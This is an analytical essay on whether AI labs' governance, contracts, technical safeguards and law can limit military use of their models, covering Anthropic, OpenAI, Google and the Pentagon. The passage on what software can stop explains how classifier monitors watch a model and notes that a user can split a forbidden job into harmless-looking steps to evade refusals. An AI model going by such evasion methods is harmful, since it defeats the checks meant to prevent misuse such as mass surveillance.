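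Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 2% stake would have cost $26 billion. Because it is listed, a shareholder could sue with about 20,600 shares at that day's closing price. OpenAI is still private, so at a valuation of $800 billion its shareholders would need a combined stake of $16 billion.

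Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder than bringing it. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit against the company's public purpose if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Many people of sound judgment approve of selling AI to the military, so that exception probably wouldn't apply. A shareholder would have a better chance if the board had never discussed the public purpose, but the company secretary can make sure it does by putting the purpose on the agenda.

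The same rule protects a board that refuses a contract, so an investor who thought Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had cost too much could also sue, but would probably lose. That protection may soon matter. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

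### The foundation that appoints OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation has the more direct power to dismiss the commercial company's directors. It also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California before they let the October 2025 restructuring go ahead. The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, and OpenAI has to give notice of major changes to its governance.

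The committee could hold back a model that might help someone make a pathogen. That power is less useful against a targeting contract, which may use a model that OpenAI has already released to everyone, because the danger then comes from what the customer does with it. A version tuned for the military might count as a new release, which would give the committee a better chance to intervene.

The Foundation would also find it awkward to dismiss the company's board, because nearly all the Foundation's directors initially sat on that board. Delaware asked that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. That is an improvement, but those two can't outvote the other Foundation directors. The Foundation would also have less money to give away if the company lost business, because its 26% share of the $800 billion company is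 worth about $208 billion.

The nonprofit has used its power over the chief executive once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, recount how pressure from Microsoft and the employees brought him back within five days, and how most of the board then left. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed. That is broadly right, though the board had also explained its decision badly, and staff may have sincerely thought it was wrecking the organisation. A future board that wants to cancel a profitable contract will know that most of the 2023 board left after defying the company's investors and staff.

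### Musk v. Altman

An outsider can also try to enforce a nonprofit's mission in court. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024. By the time of the trial he had two claims left, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). The second claim relies on an old principle that a charity must use a donation for the particular charitable purpose it was given for. Musk argued that OpenAI broke this trust by becoming a for-profit company that kept its technology closed. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer compared it to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

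When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the charitable trust claim go to trial. Her ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, explains that until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state. Courts have since let a few others sue, including donors. One court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery because the university had not appointed anyone qualified.

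The order quotes private notes that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017 while the founders argued about a for-profit company. "It would be nice to be making the billions," he wrote. The notes are good evidence that money was one of his motives. They also show that he wanted to escape Musk's control, which OpenAI says was the real issue.

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and formally adopted it two days later. The outcome was a real defeat for Musk, and William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called it "substantive" rather than technical. But the verdict form required jurors to stop if they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

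Military work was only a small part of the pleadings. Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) reports that an earlier version of the complaint objected to OpenAI's dealings with the Defense Department and to the deletion of its ban on "military and warfare". Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI dissolved safety teams to make way for security staff "whose real job is to facilitate military contracting". It also lists the manipulation of military systems among the dangers of AI. But when the judge summarised the charitable-trust claim in January, she described a dispute about profit and closed technology, and did not mention the military. Musk's side was also inconsistent about military work, since his company xAI, a plaintiff, accepted its own Pentagon award less than two months after filing the second amended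 complaint.

Musk promised to appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case from August 2026, explains that he needs the judge's permission to appeal against the first part of the case separately, because other claims, mostly about competition, are still before her. He asked for it on 19 May. By mid-August she had not granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* mentions an appeal by xAI against OpenAI, but that appeal concerns trade secrets about data centres. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining claims and any others without a final judgment, MLex (2026) reports, so the parties may settle before a higher court reviews the verdict.

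Even an appeal would probably concern only the deadline. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought Musk would struggle on appeal, because the jury had decided a question of fact and substantial evidence supported its answer.

Filing deadlines are a particular problem for anyone suing over mission drift. Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. He said the breach was complete only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on profits, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. A donor may have little to complain about after the first small step, but be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious. If the same limit applied to any claim a donor had over the military ban that OpenAI deleted in January 2024, that claim would expire in January 2027.

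The UCLA case suggests that a future donor who gave a lab money on the written condition that it never build weapons would have a much clearer claim than Musk, who had to piece a purpose together from emails and founding papers. But a lab that raises its money from investors has no such donors. For OpenAI, that leaves the attorneys general, who could sue without having donated if the Foundation neglected its charitable purpose. A state official might hesitate, though, to tell a court that supplying the national army is uncharitable.

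### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent. It added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to its PBC status because it wanted a legal commitment to safety that still let investors make money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no right to profits, so the trustees don't have the Foundation's financial reason to want more sales.

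To block a military contract, the trustees would first have to replace directors who supported it. The new directors could then order the chief executive to cancel the contract, or replace him. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. This takes time, and Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. The trustees are better placed to get the company out of a bad contract than to stop it from signing one. They would also need to know that the contract was bad, which is difficult if the work is secret and some of them have no security clearance.

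In early October 2026, the trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so he would have decided if the two groups had split over a defence contract.

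The IPO kept the trust's share and gave the seven founders new power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company they own holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%, so the founders could outvote them even if every public shareholder voted to forbid targeting contracts or to demand them.

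This arrangement removes the shareholder vote that Hart and Zingales proposed as a remedy for "amoral drift". Anthropic's limits now depend mostly on its seven founders and a handful of trustees.

They also have to plan for people who come later. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A takeover would be slow, because someone who won every seat contested in one year would control only about a third of the seats in these groups. If the trust's share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though these leave them a lot of discretion, as they do at any PBC.

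According to loops, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one requires the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust agreement was still private in early October, so outsiders couldn't check how large that majority had to be. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but means that nobody outside can vote out a trustee who has stopped paying attention.

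There is also little reason to expect the trustees to oppose military work in general. Anthropic reported that when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined them, the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, said the trust needed people who understood AI's role in "geopolitical competition". Shah welcomed Cuéllar's help as governments quickly adopt AI. The trustees may well share Amodei's view that arming democracies is part of the mission.

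The trust could still matter in a dispute like February's, though it seems more likely to protect Amodei's refusal than to force him to refuse. Alarmed investors in an ordinary company might have replaced a chief executive who wouldn't settle, but one whose board mostly answers to a trust has less to fear from them.

### Google and DeepMind's condition

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional company without these safeguards. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them a majority. They could stop any military contract, but nothing obliges them to consider a mission. Anthropic's founders have similar control over shareholder votes, but Anthropic also has a trust that can replace most of the board.

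DeepMind's founders tried to get a comparable safeguard by contract. When Google bought the London lab in 2014, they reportedly required that nobody use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never published its membership. According to the *Second Amended Complaint*, Musk had tried to stop the sale because he thought AGI would be dangerous in Google's hands. His worry about DeepMind was one reason he backed OpenAI.

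DeepMind then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, so it no longer had a separate lab whose technology it could keep from the military. In 2025 Hassabis, who had helped negotiate the original condition, co-signed the post announcing the end of Google's ban on weapons work. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon won the right to use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

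Without the text of the 2014 agreement, we can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or let it expire. Hassabis says the world has changed, and he may have changed his mind. But the condition was weak from the start, because the people best placed to enforce it were the founders, who had sold the company and gone to work for the buyer. Such a promise needs someone outside the company who can enforce it after the founders no longer want to.

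### What staff have won

Employees have no formal power over military contracts at any of these labs, yet they have the best-documented success.

| Letter | Signatories | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, April 2018 | More than 3,100 at first, later about 4,000 | Google to leave Project Maven and promise never to build warfare technology | About a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. |
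| DeepMind staff, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | An investigation into military use, an end to military access and a new oversight body | No public concession. Google dropped its ban on weapons work nine months later. |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | More than 300 at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI by 27 February | Both companies to refuse the terms that Anthropic had refused | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon that day, and Google followed in April. |

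The share of staff who signed doesn't explain these results. About 5% of Alphabet's staff signed the first letter and about 5% of DeepMind's signed the second, but only the first letter's signatories got what they asked for. Well under 1% of Google's workforce signed the 2026 letter, though its organisers had only a few days to collect names.

Giving in over Maven in 2018 cost Google little money. Press reports put the contract at $9 million to $15 million, at most about 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been a small business for Google. A dozen resignations could plausibly have cost more than the original contract, especially if they discouraged researchers Google was trying to recruit.

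Maven was also easy for staff to oppose because it was a single project for one customer, and anyone could understand its purpose, which was to pick out objects in drone footage. Staff could ask Google to end it without affecting the company's other work. A contract for a general model covers work from payroll to target selection, and employees without clearance can't see which of these the army is using it for. The DeepMind letter, for example, called for an investigation because its signatories didn't know how armies were using Google's cloud.

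Google's managers had also become less tolerant of employee protest. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A worker who signed the DeepMind letter a month later had good reason to think she might be fired if she did more than sign.

The government's attitude has changed even more. No one in the government threatened to blacklist Google for leaving Maven. Google faced no comparable punishment later in 2018 either, when it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. A lab that listens to its staff today has to consider the punishment Anthropic faced.

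Suppose Tarn's army contract is worth $100 million a year, and each researcher who resigns over it costs the company $20 million. If the contract is all Tarn stands to lose by refusing, six resignations make signing a mistake. If refusing also carries a one-in-ten chance of a blacklisting that would cost $5 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $600 million. It then takes 31 resignations to make signing a mistake, about five times as many, even though each one costs Tarn as much as before.

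"We Will Not Be Divided" seems to recognize part of this problem. It warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and it asked both companies' leaders to stand together. If every leading lab refused the same terms, the government would find it harder to punish any of them. But a letter can't bind a chief executive, and OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

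Protest still seems to have some effect. OpenAI tightened its agreement's wording on surveillance amid public criticism and complaints from its own staff, though nobody outside knows how much the staff contributed. The change suggests that staff may now have more influence over the terms of a contract than over whether the lab signs one, at least while the wording is public enough for them to read.

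Staff also have a great deal of power when nearly all of them act together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, when they forced out the board whose job was to protect the mission. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many had a financial reason to act because they were about to sell shares at a high price. To stop a military contract in the same way, hundreds of them would have to risk their shares for people they don't know.

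## Whether contracts, technical limits and law can bind military use

Boards and staff can change their minds, so people who distrust a lab look for limits outside it, in contracts, software design or the law. How well such a limit works depends on what it forbids, who checks that the military obeys, and what happens if it doesn't. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks is the best test, because OpenAI has published parts of it, while its rivals have published almost nothing of theirs.

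### A ban or a restatement of the law

OpenAI announced three red lines with the agreement: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, because the first two looked like the demands that had just ended Anthropic's deal.

The most likely explanation is that the contract forbids less than the red lines do. If the law would forbid the same things without a clause, the clause only restates the law. For example, the Pentagon agreed not to use the model for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 Act limits the use of soldiers as police, and soldiers would have to follow it and other applicable law even without the clause.

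Similarly, the clause on weapons bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". Broadband Breakfast reported in November 2026 that OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without mentioning this condition. OpenAI's own summary of the clause also omits it.

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted explicit bans that would apply even to uses the government considered legal, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies that signed in May 2026 said its agreement required human oversight "in certain situations", which could describe either kind of clause.

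A contract term that restates the law still has some value, because a breach of the law is then also a breach of contract, and OpenAI could leave without waiting for a court to rule. But OpenAI would first have to decide that the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong about the law, since they will usually have approved the practice in advance.

### One case: purchased data on Americans

The law lets the government buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant. Experts warn that AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at scale (Fortune, 2026).

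OpenAI's February wording would probably still let an official use its model to monitor Americans' private information. It required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment and several named laws, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of that information. But the Pentagon believes it already follows those laws. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a 2021 New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data, and that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden its lawyers had approved. Monitoring that follows any internal procedure is also arguably not "unconstrained".

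OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, seems to have misunderstood the law on commercially available data. When someone asked her whether the Pentagon could analyse such data at scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept points to a declassified 2022 government report that describes the Pentagon collecting it. Such a mistake matters because a company that thinks a practice is already illegal won't see any need to ban it.

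OpenAI then changed the wording. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the original had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways that AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. The clause added on 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal information. It forbids at least some surveillance that the law would otherwise allow. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best", but it was written about the first version.

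The new clause covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Agencies that pick up Americans' data while spying on foreigners call this "incidental collection" and consider it legal. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". The published clauses also leave "surveillance" undefined. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would even use the word for compiling dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

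The table compares both versions with a simple ban on using the model to analyse bulk data about Americans. The requests are invented.

| What an official asks the model to do | February wording | March wording | Simple ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use purchased phone locations to track everyone in a city | Allowed, if the Pentagon's lawyers approve | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Search purchased data for a foreign spy's contacts, and keep what turns up about Americans | Allowed | Probably allowed, as "incidental" | Forbidden |
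| Merge purchased and government records into a file on each resident, for "vetting" | Allowed, if the lawyers approve | Unclear. It depends on whether vetting counts as monitoring. | Forbidden |

The second row shows why the Pentagon might reasonably resist the simple ban. Catching foreign spies is part of its job, and some of their contacts will be American. A better clause might allow the search but require officials to delete whatever they found about people with no connection to the spy.

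OpenAI's July 2026 principles are looser than its March clause. In the principles, OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, along with specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. A programme that officials had authorised and placed under some rules might not meet that definition. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its existing contract, so the March clause presumably still applies, but a new agreement based only on the principles could be weaker than that clause.

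The two clauses that OpenAI published in March don't include its promise that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the promise was in the contract. Even if it is, its scope is uncertain. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, when it made the promise. Cyber Command is formally separate from the NSA, but Paul Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once.

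### If the law changes

A contract clause that restates the law may weaken if the law is weakened. OpenAI says this can't happen to its contract because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replies that contract law doesn't usually work this way, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules whenever it likes.

The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites one Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only for the requirement to test autonomous systems before deployment. The ban on directing weapons depends on what "Department policy" requires, and the text gives no date for that policy. If the Pentagon relaxed the policy, OpenAI would have to argue that the undated phrase referred to the old version. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question, and OpenAI could end the argument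 by releasing them. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that nothing else would clarify the terms. Mulligan told one critic that she did not feel obliged to share the language.

### What software can stop

OpenAI says its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they don't depend on contract wording alone. It keeps control of its "safety stack", the training and software that block forbidden requests. It also runs the model on cloud servers rather than handing over a copy, and has staff with security clearances working with the military.

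A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model has only the information it is given. From a list of phone locations without names or place names, it may be unable to distinguish soldiers abroad from shoppers in Ohio. An official can also split a forbidden job into steps that look harmless. Labs therefore add classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main one and can block it. These may detect a pattern across many requests if they are trained to detect it.

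OpenAI argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the weapon itself. The argument is good when an enemy has jammed a drone's radio link, but weaker when the link works, because the drone could then fly on simple software and get its targets from a model in a data centre. Cloud hosting also does nothing to prevent mass surveillance, since anyone analysing millions of records would use a data centre anyway.

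The main benefit of hosting is that the lab can still update its classifiers or cut off a customer. By contrast, Anthropic showed in court that it could not change or turn off a copy of Claude that the military had already installed.

The staff who would have to watch the Pentagon are few compared with its more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. According to The Intercept, CNBC reported that Altman told employees Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

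OpenAI also claims that other labs relied mainly on usage policies. Mowshowitz disputes this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws partly on private sources. He reports that Anthropic's model for classified networks had classifiers and was trained to refuse some requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The monitoring claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's evidence that it could not see how the military used an installed model, unless engineers on site could see more than head office could. If he is right, OpenAI's technical safeguards are less of an advance than it suggests.

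Effective technical limits now carry a legal risk too, because the D.C. Circuit has held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it.

### The request for fewer refusals

A customer can also ask the lab to weaken these safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The request appears in update P00003 to the 2025 deal. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

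The paperwork The Intercept obtained makes this harder to accept, though not impossible. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was.

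Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain how it had passed several checks and been released as final, but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

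Both accounts could be true if two versions had the same number and OpenAI signed the one without the clause. Government offices lose track of drafts. But the people offering this explanation would be embarrassed by the clause, and they could settle the matter by releasing the signed text.

The phrase would matter less if other safeguards remained. A model that rarely refuses could still run behind a strict classifier, and OpenAI says it doesn't supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. Moving the limits from the model into a separate filter would make it easier to fix mistakes in them, but also easier to remove them under pressure.

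### Who would notice a breach

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to know about the breach. In February it said its system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In a July document, it wrote more cautiously that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings. The same document says OpenAI shouldn't deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee them, so in those settings OpenAI would depend on government inspectors.

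A supplier can learn of a breach late, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, Microsoft ordered a new review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

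Microsoft did eventually enforce the rule, but the system had been running since 2022, and journalists were the ones who uncovered it. Microsoft owned the servers but didn't read what its customers stored there, out of respect for their privacy. A lab can therefore run the cloud its customer uses and still not know what the customer is doing. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere, so the cutoff ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but may not have ended the surveillance itself.

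Detection is probably harder when the customer is the Pentagon, because a source who gives a reporter classified records risks prison. In July OpenAI suggested audit logs and misuse classifiers for high-risk work, which would help if someone independent could read the results. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns in its report on the business of military AI that industry leaders are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in, and adds that military AI has faced "minimal transparency".

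Even a lab that finds out may not have much of a threat to make. An army that cares only about costs will keep its word if

*value of the forbidden use < chance the lab finds out × chance it then leaves × cost of replacing it*

Suppose a forbidden use of Tarn's model is worth $30 million to the army, and replacing Tarn would cost $200 million. If Tarn has a 20% chance of finding out and a 50% chance of leaving if it does, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the army breaks the rule. Good audit logs might raise the chance of discovery to 80%, which would raise the expected penalty to $80 million, and the army would obey the rule.

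If the army instead has a second supplier ready, so that replacing Tarn costs only $20 million, it breaks the rule even if it is certain that Tarn will find out and leave. The Pentagon signed up eight companies for its classified networks, which protected it against losing any one of them and made each company's threat to leave much weaker. Officials may obey a contract out of principle or to avoid a scandal, but a contract is supposed to work even with officials who lack those motives.

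The Pentagon can write contract terms that are easier to enforce. In October 2026 it issued model contract language requiring AI to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers may have to hand over documentation and must answer a written notice of a possible violation within 15 business days. The White House memo behind the policy also tells agencies to support ending a contract for default if a supplier refuses to fix a problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can.

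A lab could ask for the same enforcement rights against the Pentagon, with access to logs, a deadline for the Pentagon to answer a complaint, and automatic suspension of the disputed use if it doesn't. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract may include similar terms.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's contract relies on it. The current version, from January 2023, says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive those reviews when the military need is urgent.

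The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. This limits OpenAI's clause, which applies only where some rule "requires human control". If "appropriate" judgment can mean choosing the area and type of target in advance, the directive might never require human control of an individual attack, and the clause would then forbid very little.

Definitions are a problem for the directive too. According to the summary of *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), "no one can agree" on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than start again. That would also help labs, since a lab can't enforce a ban on something that it and its customer define differently.

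The Pentagon is expanding its capacity for autonomous warfare. The New York Times reported in August 2026 on the use of fully autonomous drones, according to The Intercept. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a path to a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The Army followed a day later with plans that include fielding "autonomous fires" (weapons that can shoot with little human control) by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This buildup does not necessarily violate the directive, but it gives the department more reasons to loosen it.

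### Congress

A statute would be harder to loosen, but so far Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither requirement bans any weapon. Warren (2026) told Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

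The bills for fiscal 2027 may not change that. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so it would organise this kind of warfare rather than restrict it. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July. The full Senate had not voted on its bill by November, and one analyst expected it to slip into early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

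A lack of money may restrain the Pentagon sooner. The administration wanted nearly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group through a separate spending bill, which analysts think probably won't pass now that Democrats have won both houses. A budget cut would reduce how many weapons the Pentagon can buy, but it wouldn't restrict how the Pentagon may use them.

Warren wrote to Hegseth in March and again in July. In the July letter, she asked whether he planned to change Directive 3000.09, how officials decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and whether the department uses AI to select targets or analyse bulk data about Americans. She also asked whether the eight companies' contracts allow incidental surveillance, the gap in OpenAI's March clause. She said earlier requests from Congress had produced no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". No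 reply appears to be public.

Hegseth had little to fear from ignoring the senator, because a senator acting alone can't force him to answer. That could change in January, when Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Banner and Backbone reports that a former congressional investigator expects the chairs to look into AI and drone policy.

OpenAI backs legislation on the riskiest military uses, but in its post it doesn't name a bill or specify what such a law should forbid, so it has given up little so far by offering its support.

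### Rules from abroad and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a police force later starts using the same system, the exclusion no longer applies. A lab that sells a general model in Europe therefore still has duties under the Act, but those duties don't cover a version built only for an army.

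Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026. More than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. If those two countries stayed out of a treaty, it would not bind their armies, which most need its limits.

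The White House accord of September 2026 is unusual because the labs signed it themselves. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Donald Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Limit | What it forbids | Who checks | What follows a breach | Whom it binds |
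|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that don't allow "appropriate" human judgment | Senior Pentagon officials | Action inside the department | The state |
| Reporting duties in defence acts | Nothing, but the Pentagon must disclose its decisions | Congress | Hearings, subpoenas or less money | The state |
| EU AI Act | Nothing in purely military systems | European regulators, for civilian uses | Fines, for civilian uses | Labs, but not in purely military work |
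| UN treaty, if countries agree on one | Whatever they agree | Probably other members | Probably diplomatic pressure | States that join |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | An external auditor | No legal penalty | Labs, by promise only |

No law in the table stops a lab from selling a model for a fully autonomous weapon. If OpenAI's contract forbids that use, the ban binds the Pentagon, and OpenAI could agree to remove it.

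A law that binds only the state could still limit military use more effectively than most red lines. The Pentagon's agreements with the labs allow "lawful" uses, so if Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data on Americans, none of the agreements would allow it any longer. This would apply to every lab, whether or not it had fought for limits, so no lab could win the work by being less scrupulous.

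## Whether the answer changes as systems approach AGI

The labs and the Pentagon have so far argued over models that many people would not call AGI. To guess what a lab would do with AGI, we have to ask which of today's incentives would strengthen or weaken as models improve.

The military's fee would probably matter less to a lab as its systems approached AGI. By October 2026, a year of the Pentagon award was worth only about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, and an AI that could do most office work would earn far more from civilian customers.

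Staff would also lose influence, which has been the most effective check so far. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most of a lab's employees by the time it could overpower a government. In the earlier example, each researcher who resigned cost Tarn $20 million, so 31 resignations outweighed the $600 million expected penalty for refusing the army. If AI did most of the research and each resignation cost $2 million, it would take 301 resignations to outweigh the same penalty.

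As systems approach AGI, the state's interest in the lab would grow, perhaps enormously, because a system that could decide a war is worth more to a government than any commercial contract is to a lab.

### Why the state might take control

Aschenbrenner thinks the American government will step in before a private company builds superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He argues that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that foreign spies would steal the model from any company that guarded it alone. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon, and that competing labs would race through the most dangerous stage when they ought to slow down.

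He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily a formal nationalisation. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and they might merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He says he is mainly predicting this rather than recommending it, but he plainly thinks it is the least bad option. If he is right, a lab could end up doing military work whatever its owners wanted, for reasons that have little to do with profit.

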